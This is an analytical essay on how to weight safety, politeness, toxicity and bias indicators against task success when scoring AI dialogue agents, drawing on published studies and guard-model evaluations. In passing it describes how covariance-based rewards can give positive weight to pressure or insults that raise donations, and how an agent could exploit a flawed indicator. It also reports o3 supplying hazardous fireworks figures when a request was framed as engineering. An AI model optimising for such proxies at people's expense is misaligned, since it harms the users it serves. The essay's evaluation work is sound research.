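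Calculating each weight from a separate correlation also gives steadier results in a small dataset. A regression on all 50 secondary attributes would estimate 50 weights from 577 dialogues, or fewer than 12 dialogues per weight, and personality questionnaires overlap so much that some of those weights would be very unstable. The double counting is tolerable in a measure of success, though it is still a flaw, since three versions of the same prediction should not add up to a prediction three times as large.

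The same weights cause problems when used for safety. A good estimate of how well the fundraising went should ignore an insult that made no difference to the donation, but a measure of respect should still count it. Sanders and colleagues write that the definition of acceptability should not allow discriminatory responses or deliberate malice. To meet that requirement, a designer needs to base the weights on something other than covariance with donations.

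### Weights from a joint regression

The smallest change is to predict the donation from all the attributes together, as PARADISE did with user satisfaction. This removes the double counting, because two copies of the same attribute share one weight. But hate speech that never occurs still gets no weight, insults that don't reduce donations still get roughly zero, and pressure that increases donations still gets a positive weight.

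A joint regression is technically better than setting each weight separately, but it can be worse for courtesy. Althoff and colleagues found that sentiment was no longer significantly linked to getting a pizza once their regression accounted for the other variables. The coefficient for strongly positive sentiment was 0.14, with a standard error of 0.08, compared with 0.27 for gratitude and 0.81 for including a picture, usually as evidence of need. They suggest that sentiment may overlap with other attributes, since positive requests tended to be longer and to promise a favour in return. Those correlations were only 0.10 and 0.08, so the overlap can't have hidden much of an effect, and sentiment probably mattered little to begin with. A designer who switched from separate weights to a joint regression on these requests would reward a positive tone less.

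In both methods, the donors' behaviour determines how much weight respect gets. If people give as much to a rude fundraiser as to a respectful one, respect gets no weight. In a regression on satisfaction surveys, like PARADISE's, the weight depends instead on the ratings of the people who fill in the survey. This is an improvement as long as they are also the people the agent might mistreat.

### Weights set by hand

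Designers can simply choose the weights. *SAW (2026)* describes weights fixed in advance as standard practice when developers train language models on several rewards, such as correctness and safety, and proposes changing them as training proceeds. (The method in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) also changes them, and in the opposite direction to a covariance weight, since it raises an objective's weight when that objective's covariance with the training signal gets too low.)

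Jaques and colleagues used eight rewards, including the positive tone of the bot, the positive tone of the user and the user's laughter. They weighted four of them at 0.10 and four at 0.15. They tried only three sets of weights and chose between them by chatting with the resulting bots, which is a weak basis for deciding how an agent should treat people. But they also explain that somebody may have to make this decision, because in many practical applications the designer may need language that is appropriate, positive and polite even if some users then think less of the conversation. A covariance weight can't express this preference. If polite replies make users like the conversation less, politeness covaries negatively with their ratings and lowers the score.

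The effects of a hand-chosen weight are harder to predict than they seem. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine language models as assistants that answer requests by calling online services. Each model held 2,620 dialogues with a simulated user, who made three requests in each. A language model graded five aspects of every dialogue from 0 to 1, and Gholami and colleagues combined the grades using fixed weights. The last column below multiplies each weight by the gap between the best and worst model on that aspect, which is the most the aspect can move one model's total relative to another's.

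| Aspect | Weight | Lowest and highest model average | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.708 to 0.866 | 0.047 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.581 to 0.788 | 0.041 |
| Efficiency | 0.20 | 0.433 to 0.696 | 0.053 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.836 to 0.924 | 0.018 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | 0.569 to 0.908 | 0.034 |

Correctness has the largest weight, but efficiency has the largest effect because the models differ more in efficiency. Consistency has the same weight as efficiency and about a third of its effect. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest calls to outside services and got the highest total, 0.817, although it resolved only 56.3% of the requests, the second-lowest rate of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved the most, 69.6%, and came second with 0.809. On one problem, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 even though it failed all three requests. Across all nine models, the rankings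 by total score and by success had a correlation of 0.23.

None of the five aspects is politeness or safety, so rudeness lowers an assistant's score only if the judge marks it down under one of them. Adding a safety aspect would not help much by itself. Suppose it had a weight of 0.30, the same as correctness, and one model produced hate speech in 1% of its dialogues while another never did. Their totals would differ by 0.003, far less than the models already differ in any other aspect. Standardising the attribute first would correct for this, as it does in the acceptability score, but the designer would still have to calculate how much a single hateful dialogue lowers the total, because the weight alone does not show this.

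### Weights from human preferences

Designers can also show people pairs of dialogues, ask which is better, and fit the weights so that the preferred dialogue tends to get the higher score. If people prefer a polite dialogue that raised nothing to an insulting one that raised a dollar, the fitted weight has to make the difference in politeness worth more than a dollar. The penalty can then exceed the average donation, and conduct that raises money can still get a negative weight.

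This method is also the best way to handle the missing hate speech. Raters are judging conduct, so they can compare invented dialogues without knowing how much a real persuadee would have donated. This makes it possible to set the penalty for an insult without insulting a real person.

The value of respect now depends on who the raters are and what they see. A user may enjoy a joke at the expense of a group that isn't in the conversation, and the people in that group don't get to rate it. Jaques and colleagues gave users buttons for approving or disapproving of each reply, but found the votes too sparse to be a good training signal. The bot trained on the votes got no more approval than the bots trained on other rewards. The votes were more useful for choosing what to measure. Jaques and colleagues started with 30 possible rewards and kept those that were clearly higher in replies that users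 had approved of, which ruled out conversation length, for example. Their raters were online workers in the United States, and they recommend collecting conversations and judgements from a more diverse and representative group before anyone deploys a system trained this way.

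## What sentiment, politeness, hate-speech and bias indicators measure

An acceptability score reflects only what its indicators detect, whatever weights the designer chooses. Sentiment, politeness, respect, hate speech and bias are different things, so an indicator of one can miss the others. For example, a cheerful text can be insulting, a curt reply can be kind, and an agent can be biased without ever writing an offensive sentence.

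### Sentiment, politeness and respect

A sentiment classifier measures only the tone of a text. It will probably classify "Your flight is cancelled and the next one leaves on Thursday" as negative, however considerate the agent is, because the news is bad.

Politeness is about how a speaker treats the listener. The standard account comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose list of strategies still underlies computational research, according to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025). In their account, people want others to like and value them, and they also want to be free to do as they please. Thanks, praise and friendliness serve the first wish and count as positive politeness. Negative politeness serves the second by making a request seem smaller or easier to refuse, as in "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly look at this?"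 (The "negative" has nothing to do with sentiment.)

The best-known dataset in this area is the Stanford Politeness Corpus, introduced in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). It contains nearly 11,000 requests by Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Each request is two sentences long and ends in a question. Five annotators in the United States rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining it as an email from a co-worker. The researchers standardised each annotator's ratings, averaged the five scores for each request, and checked which features of the Wikipedia requests went with high and low ratings.

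| Feature of the request | Average politeness |
|---|---|
| Gratitude ("I really appreciate...") | 0.87 |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | 0.49 |
| "Could you" or "Would you" | 0.47 |
| Positive words | 0.12 |
| "Can you" or "Will you" | 0.09 |
| Negative words | −0.13 |
| "Please" at the start | −0.30 |
| Insisting on facts ("In fact you did...") | −0.38 |

Politeness scores for requests average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On this scale, requests with positive words are barely politer than the rest, so sentiment is a weak stand-in for politeness, at least in requests. Even "please" doesn't always make a request politer, since "Please do this" is closer to an order.

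Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then trained a classifier on such features and on individual words. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a request is polite. On Wikipedia requests it was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a new set of human annotators. When it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, compared with 80.9% for humans.

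These figures cover only the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests. In the two middle quarters of the Wikipedia data, all five annotators agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite in 8% and 3% of cases. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) also trained and tested only on the top and bottom quarters. The reported accuracy therefore doesn't apply to moderately polite language, which is probably what a customer-service agent produces most of the time. An agent also refuses, explains and advises, but the corpus contains only requests.

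Respect is harder to define. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues quote Kaplan's remark that people want to be "paid respect" and that politeness markers are "the coin of that payment". On this view, politeness is the outward sign of respect, which means taking another person's interests and choices seriously. People can be polite without being respectful, as when a persuader ignores three refusals and writes "Would you perhaps reconsider, please?" Politeness also varies with what a speaker needs from the listener. The same researchers found that polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to be elected to higher-status positions, and that they became less polite after winning.

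A classifier for respect would have to identify what the person wanted and whether the agent took it into account. That requires the whole conversation, and often facts from outside it, such as whether the person could afford the donation.

### Toxicity and hate speech

Toxicity is a broad term for harmful language. Most researchers have used the definition from Perspective API, a free online service by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The definition covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. The service gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

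According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a Perspective toxicity score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of people would object to the text, or that the text is more severe than one scored 0.6. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to an artificial collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike real conversation. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and also likely to drive people away, but under their instructions, the annotators who labeled comments for the model could mark one as toxic for either reason alone.

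Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity. It attacks people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or sexual orientation. "You're an idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech. Hate speech also doesn't need rude words, as in "The street has been so much nicer since those families from the mosque left." A hate-speech classifier outputs a label or a probability for a text. So does a guard model, which is a language model trained to judge whether a message breaks a safety policy.

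Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often blurred this distinction, framing a question about hate speech or political incivility and then answering it with the toxicity score. When other researchers compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, the best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

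In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024) distinguish three kinds of toxicity. Explicit toxicity is in the words themselves, as with slurs and threats. Implicit toxicity is in the meaning rather than the words. Contextual toxicity appears only when a reply is read together with what came before it, so "Yes, absolutely" can be harmless or toxic depending on the question it answers.

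### Why one dialogue can't show bias

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of bias in this field. A system may produce offensive stereotypes, which a classifier can look for in a single text. It may also work less well for some groups than for others, or treat them differently. This second kind of bias is a difference between groups, so it is a property of many dialogues rather than any single one.

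An agent that takes hotel bookings might turn away 10% of callers with English names and 20% of callers with Arabic names, each time politely explaining that the hotel is full. Sometimes the hotel is full, so no single refusal proves discrimination, and it can be seen only by comparing the two rates.

Comparing refusal rates between groups takes many conversations. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) did the calculations for comparing a classifier's error rates between languages, and the same statistics apply to refusals. If the usual rate is 10%, an 80% chance of detecting a group with a 20% rate requires about 200 cases per group. For a 15% rate, it requires about 800. Even if ten groups all have a true rate of 10%, chance alone will make the highest and lowest measured rates differ by about nine percentage points on average when each group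 has 100 cases.

The acceptability score needs a value for each dialogue, and an attribute gets no weight if its value is the same for every dialogue. The gap between the two groups is a single number, so it would get no weight if a designer entered it for every dialogue.

A better approach is to repeat a conversation, changing only what signals group membership, and compare the replies. Dinan and colleagues describe work of this kind by Liu and others (2019), which measured differences in the politeness or sentiment of a chatbot's replies. Changing a pronoun's gender in the prompt could turn a positive reply negative, and prompts in African American English drew more offensive replies.

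The difference between the ratings of the paired replies can be calculated for a single dialogue, so it could be included in that dialogue's score. But the second conversation has to be simulated, because a real caller can't repeat the call as a different person. A language model's replies also vary at random, so one pair is weak evidence of bias. Any errors in the classifier that rates the replies will affect the comparison too.

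### Four invented replies

The differences between these attributes matter most where the indicators' readings conflict with common sense. Classifiers of the kinds described above would probably give the readings below, which are inferred from the features those classifiers rely on, not from test results.

| Agent's reply | Sentiment | Politeness | Toxicity or hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry, we have no tables tonight. Thank you for calling!" (said only to callers with Arabic names, while tables are free) | Neutral to positive | High | None |
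| "What a wonderful effort! Clear thinking isn't for everyone, and that's lovely too!" | Positive | High | Low |
| "Stop. Don't take those pills together. They could kill you. Ring your doctor now." | Negative | Low | Low to moderate |
| "Thank you for being so open. I completely agree." (after the user has called the neighbours by a slur) | Positive | High | None |

The advice about the pills is the only decent reply of the four, but it gets the worst scores because it consists of orders and mentions death. A softer version ("You might perhaps want to check with your doctor at some point") would score better but could get somebody killed. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* summarises some recent models that treat polite speech as a compromise between being accurate, making the listener feel good, and appearing both kind and honest. A politeness indicator picks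 up the effort to make the listener feel good but can't measure accuracy.

A better classifier that still reads only the reply would miss the problem with both the restaurant's refusal and the agreement with the slur, because the reply doesn't contain the necessary evidence. Judging the refusal requires knowing how the restaurant treated other callers and how many tables were free, while judging the agreement requires reading the user's message. A classifier that reads the whole dialogue will probably detect the slur, but it will then penalise the agent for what the user said, and it would penalise an agent that objected just as much.

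### Causing harm by agreeing

Dinan and colleagues studied chatbots that are trained on huge numbers of online conversations and then generate their own replies. They distinguish three ways such a chatbot can do harm.

The "instigator effect" is harm that the system itself starts. One example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft quickly shut down in 2016 after it produced hateful messages. Toxicity and hate-speech indicators suit this problem best.

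The "yea-sayer effect" occurs when a system agrees with something harmful or fails to respond to it properly. Dinan and colleagues also call this the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that turned people's statements back on them without understanding them. The risk is common because, by one estimate they cite, between 5% and 30% of what users write to chatbots is abusive.

The "impostor effect" occurs when a system gives unsafe advice in an emergency or on a medical question. In one recorded exchange, a person told the voice assistant Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock. The person concluded that it was fine to drink until ten, but doing so could have been fatal. Siri's reply would have received a perfect score on a politeness or toxicity indicator because nothing in it was rude.

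*Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), a shorter follow-up, adds that a system can react defensively or dismissively when a user corrects it.

Dinan and colleagues sent each chatbot 510 insulting generalisations, such as "Women are foolish", and tried three automatic ways of telling whether it agreed. The first counted a reply as agreement if it had positive sentiment, the second if it contained no negation, and the third if a classifier that also read the user's message judged the reply offensive.

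The three methods gave very different results. For DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit discussions, 76% of replies had positive sentiment and the context-reading classifier judged 72% offensive, but only 4% were free of negation. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree, so the word "don't" made them look like disagreement. BlenderBot, another chatbot, mostly began with "I don't think", which sometimes led to disagreement and sometimes to "that's an unpopular opinion". Its larger version still had positive sentiment in 63% of replies. A score that counted positive sentiment as respect would have rewarded both chatbots for a similar tone, although DialoGPT was agreeing with the insults.

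Three of the researchers then labelled 75 replies by hand. They agreed with each other fairly well on whether a reply affirmed the insult, but all three concluded that affirmation was the wrong thing to measure. A reply such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that" isn't a good answer to a bigoted message, even though it doesn't affirm the insult. They suggest detecting bigoted messages and answering with a reply that experts have written in advance.

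Classifiers that read the conversation can help. Villate-Castillo and colleagues first check a reply on its own with two standard toxicity detectors. If it passes, ToxDialogDefender, a detector they trained on dialogues, checks it against the chat history. They also cite evidence that context does not always help. In one study, showing annotators the context changed few of their labels. In another, context could increase both false positives and false negatives, depending on the data.

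### How many insults get through

Dinan and colleagues also tested their tools for detecting offensive language on 500 messages from conversations in which people had deliberately provoked a chatbot. Human annotators had labelled each message safe or unsafe. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Dinan and colleagues report.

| Tool | Unsafe messages caught, of 217 | Safe messages flagged, of 283 |
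|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 15 | 1 |
| Classifier trained on dialogues | 107 | 45 |
| Perspective API | 75 | 16 |

The word list was almost never wrong when it flagged something, but it missed 93% of the unsafe messages. The dialogue classifier caught about half of them and raised the most false alarms. In a separate test on friendly small talk, it flagged "I'm more of a whiskey guy", perhaps because its training data treated talk of alcohol with a stranger as inappropriate. The first test dates from 2021 and used even older tools on messages that were unusually hard to classify.

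False alarms are especially harmful to a covariance weight because they add ordinary dialogues to the flagged group, which narrows the gap in donations that sets the penalty.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 training dialogues contain hate speech, and those 10 raise half a standard deviation less than the others. A perfect indicator would give a penalty of 0.5. An indicator with the error rates that Perspective had on the 500 messages would detect 3 or 4 of the 10 and also flag about 56 of the 990 harmless dialogues. Only about 6% of the flagged dialogues would be hateful, and the penalty would shrink to roughly 0.03. Those error rates are a harsh assumption, because most training dialogues are calmer than the 500 messages. In the test on friendly small talk, Perspective flagged only 0.56% of BlenderBot's replies. With that rate of false alarms, the penalty would be about 0.2, still less than half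 of what it should be.

A noisy indicator therefore makes the agent look safer to ignore. A weight set by hand doesn't shrink because of noise, but it applies the full penalty to every false alarm, and false alarms affect some people more than others.

### Whose language gets flagged

Two studies found that hate-speech classifiers were biased against African American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets learned the correlation and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its author self-identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on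 five sets of Twitter data and found the same kind of bias in all five.

Part of the problem starts with the annotators. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) also measured annotators' beliefs and found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs. Even the average of all annotators' ratings depends on who took part.

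In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from using signs of dialect. This substantially lowered its rate of false alarms on African American English and hardly affected its accuracy otherwise.

If developers use a biased classifier to change how a language model writes, the model becomes biased too. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produce less toxic text. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, two steered it away from toxic words as it wrote, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on the same set of online comments labeled for toxicity.

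The first measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The other method had an adjustable strength. Without steering, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English tweets as on equivalent White-Aligned tweets. At the method's highest strengths, the ratio approached 400.

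Xu and colleagues then gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each variety, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the unmodified GPT-2. All four methods made the output less toxic, but most also made it less fluent. Quality was consistently worse after prompts in African American English, where every modified model tended to change the subject.

GPT-2 is obsolete and modern training methods differ, so these numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The same problem could still occur wherever a classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse and a procedure steers the model away from text the classifier flags. Customers who write in that dialect would then get worse service from an agent that its developers had tried to make safer. An indicator that scores the user's messages as well as the agent's would also give these conversations lower scores,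 so an agent would look worse the more of these customers it served.

### Language models as judges

As of 2026, developers often use language models to judge text. These are clearly better than word lists but still uneven. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the online-safety company Tuteliq, tested five freely available systems in eleven languages. Two were older types, a list of offensive words and a toxicity classifier. The other three were guard models, PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard.

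HateCheck and its multilingual edition are collections of test sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. One group of sentences is hateful but contains no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Another is harmless but resembles hate speech, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" or a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. A system that reacts to individual words rather than the meaning of the whole sentence will struggle to tell the two groups apart.

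The table shows some of the languages. The ranking score is the chance that PolyGuard rates a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The last column gives a comparable figure for individual native speakers.

| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard (larger) | Hateful missed, Qwen3Guard (larger) | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hateful missed, PolyGuard | Ranking, PolyGuard | Native speakers |
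|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

PolyGuard catches almost all hateful English sentences, but it also flags most of the harmless ones. Neither model does much better than guessing in Arabic and romanised Hindi, although PolyGuard was trained on both. The larger guard models averaged 0.81 across the other nine languages, compared with 0.65 for the small one. The extra size made almost no difference in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between these two languages and the rest was wider for the larger models.

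Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored clearly below the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers scored only 0.70 and labelled 55% of the harmless sentences as hateful, so their score was easier to match. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the test is somewhat unfair to the guard models, which were built to judge requests to an AI assistant under a broad safety policy. But a designer who adds a ready-made guard model to a fundraising agent's score would also be using it outside its intended task, in much the same way. Sabadin and colleagues also note that the sentences in the two groups look alike but are not exact pairs.

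The small guard model flagged 64% to 66% of sentences that quote or mention hate speech in order to oppose it. A score that uses these flags would therefore often penalise an agent that repeats a user's slur to object to it, but not one that politely replies "I completely agree". Including such an indicator in the score could thus favour the worse reply.

Sabadin and colleagues cite two other recent papers with similar findings. In RTP-LX (2025), language models judged text in 28 languages and had difficulty with harm that depends on context, particularly subtle content such as microaggressions and bias. SEAHateCheck (2026) found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog and continuing trouble with implicit hate.

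Politeness is also harder to measure across languages, because a polite sentence may not stay polite in translation, though a hateful one usually stays hateful. The Stanford corpus reflects how Americans rate English requests, so even a judge that matched its ratings perfectly would be measuring politeness by American norms.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems should assess what a message does, such as asking for secrecy or demanding payment, because such acts occur in every language. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but innocent from an older sister planning a surprise. They have not yet tested this approach, and they say the necessary test sets don't exist for grooming, coercion or scams. The indicator would also need data on who is speaking to whom, which means collecting more private information about them.

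### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw is closing Perspective, for years the standard tool for measuring toxicity. The *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and cites advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's changing mission. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues use Perspective's closure to argue that researchers should build and control their own measuring instruments. They surveyed 241 papers about or using Perspective. In 83, it was one of the systems evaluated. Another 50 used it to study online discussions, 29 to remove toxic text from training data, and 61 to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. Perspective was free and fast, covered 18 languages and came from a Google company. Once enough people had used it, others needed it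 to compare their results.

The most concrete harm came from Jigsaw retraining the model behind its toxicity-scoring service without giving the versions numbers that researchers could cite. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old texts after the model had changed. In RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of sentence openings, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic ones fell by 49%. Rescoring also altered the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that compares models, so a developer's model could have moved up or down without being changed.

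An acceptability score would drift in the same way, because its means and standard deviations stay fixed after training. Suppose toxicity had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in those dialogues, with a weight of −0.2. If an update then lowers every toxicity score by 0.05, each new dialogue scores half a standard deviation lower on toxicity, and its acceptability score rises by 0.1. On a performance chart, this would look like a small improvement in the agent's behavior.

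Hartmann and colleagues also object to circular use of Perspective by some developers, who removed the text it flagged from their training data and then used it to grade the resulting model. If Perspective wrongly flagged African American English, the training data contained less of that dialect, and the developers could not detect the loss from the grade. The same problem arises when developers select and evaluate an agent with one indicator, even if the agent has not yet learned to exploit the indicator's mistakes.

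Their evidence for numbered versions and independent evaluation is strong. The case that researchers would have built something better is weaker, because Perspective beat the academic models even though it performed very poorly at detecting hate speech in real-world data. Hartmann and colleagues concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be worse. A classifier kept at one version also gradually misses more slurs and coded language as these change.

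None of the examined replacements for Perspective solves both main problems, which are keeping the instrument stable and defining exactly what it measures. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Users of open guard models can write their own definition of harm into the instructions, so two teams using the same model may measure different things.

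For now, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible and otherwise open models with fixed versions. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that others can compare new tools with it, but few of a company's own customer dialogues will be among them. A developer whose score includes a Perspective term has until 31 December to run the old dialogues through both Perspective and its replacement. After that, nobody will be able to tell how much of a change in the score comes from the agent and how much from the new indicator.

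## Ways to combine the goal with safety in one rule

With a higher weight on safety, it takes a larger donation to offset an insult, but under any weighted sum a large enough donation still can. Few people would object if a quick answer made up for a clumsy greeting, but many would object if a dollar made up for a slur. A designer who shares that objection needs a rule that limits or forbids compensation.

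Suppose a persuadee says money is tight, and a fundraising agent can choose among four replies. Each reply has a success score for how likely it is to bring in a donation, and a safety score where 1 means harmless and respectful. The replies and scores are invented.

| Reply | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Children are starving and you can't find one dollar?" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: "I understand. Could you manage ten cents, though? It all helps." | 0.6 | 0.6 |
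| C: "Of course. If things get easier, our website takes small gifts." | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| D: "I can't help you any further. Goodbye." | 0 | 1 |

Most of the evidence on such choices comes from general-purpose assistants, where the goal is helpfulness rather than the donation. Developers typically train one model to predict how helpful people would find a reply and another to predict how harmful it is, then combine the two outputs.

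### Adding success and safety

A weighted sum scores each reply as its success plus w times its safety. With w = 0.3, A scores 0.96, B 0.78, C 0.69 and D 0.30. A is 0.4 less safe than B, but at this weight that lowers its score by only 0.12, which its 0.3 lead in success outweighs.

Raising the weight eventually defeats A, but it never makes B the winner. B beats A when

0.6 + 0.6w > 0.9 + 0.2w

which requires w to be above 0.75. B beats C when

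0.6 + 0.6w > 0.4 + 0.95w

which requires w to be below 0.57. No number meets both conditions.

| Weight on safety | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | A |
| 0.67 to 8 | C |
| Above 8 | D |

B loses even though it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other reply dominates it. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of dominance, in which one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A is less safe than B, and C and D are less successful, so none of them dominates B.

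The sum misses B because a mixture of A and C does better on average. An agent that used A 47% of the time and C 53% of the time would average 0.63 on success and 0.60 on safety, slightly better than B on success and equal on safety. On a graph of success against safety, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can't select a point like that. But each person receives only one reply, so 47% of people would get the remark about starving children under the mixture, compared with none under B.

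This also makes the weight harder to tune than it looks. As w passes 0.67, the winner's safety jumps straight from 0.2 to 0.95. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. The obvious weights are 0.75 and 0.25, but a model trained with them may not behave as the user intended. The paper proposes training a small set of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every weighting, so that a developer can look at how the models behave before choosing. This is sensible, but "optimal" here means optimal for some weighted sum. In the example, A, C and D would make a complete set, so a developer who inspected all three would not find B.

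Sums remain popular because they produce a single number that any training method can use, and a designer can shift the balance by changing one weight. They also tolerate small errors. If the safety indicator is off by 0.1 and has a weight of 0.3, the total is off by 0.03, which changes the ranking only of replies whose scores were already close. The objection to sums is that they always trade safety for progress toward the goal at a fixed rate, however little safety is left.

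Better training methods don't remove that objection. Chen and colleagues studied models that learn from pairs of replies, where the better reply on one objective is often the worse one on another. In 60% of 92,858 pairs of summaries, people preferred the longer summary for quality, so it lost on conciseness. Ordinary training uses a weighted sum of the changes that would improve each objective, which can improve one while harming the other. Their method adjusts each training step towards whichever objective would otherwise gain least, and caps the adjustment to respect the chosen weights.

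They compared this with two methods that use plain weighted sums, on four small models, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, the judge preferred the new method's replies in 53% to 77% of cases. With equal weights, the range was 47% to 71%, and when harmlessness had most of the weight, the new method lost some comparisons, including one with 43%. They had told the judge to put harmlessness first, so the method apparently helps most where the weights alone would neglect it. But the researchers prove that training settles at a point where small changes no longer improve the weighted sum. The method is therefore a better way of training on a sum, and it would not favor B any more than a plain sum does.

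### Multiplying success by safety

If the score is success × safety, A gets 0.18, B 0.36, C 0.38 and D 0, so C narrowly wins. Success never exceeds 1, so a reply with a safety of 0.2 can score at most 0.2, and a completely unsafe reply scores 0.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used this rule in training GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. One of them, o3, gave detailed figures for igniting fireworks material from 25 metres away when the request read like an engineering exercise. It refused when a more suspicious wording asked for the same figures. The new training judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent:

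reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. A reply that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy scores 1 for safety, a severe violation scores 0, and a borderline reply falls in between. A reply can score high on helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

The indirect route matters because, without it, the product gives a refusal like D a score of 0, the same as the worst possible insult. If D included an explanation and a referral to a service for people in financial difficulty, and this raised its helpfulness to 0.4, it would score 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and beat C.

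Yuan and colleagues asked outside reviewers to compare replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illegal behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair of replies without knowing which model wrote which. The controlled comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training, and the production comparison used o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
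|---|---|---|
| Controlled: replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| Production: replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| Production: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures leave out ties. The remaining failures also became milder. Among unsafe replies to questions about biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled comparison, safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests, but the researchers think this decline consists mostly of less severe violations. Multiplying graded safety and helpfulness scores could well produce this pattern, because a slightly unsafe reply with a safety of 0.8 and a helpfulness of 0.9 scores 0.72, while a refusal with a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.6 scores only 0.6.

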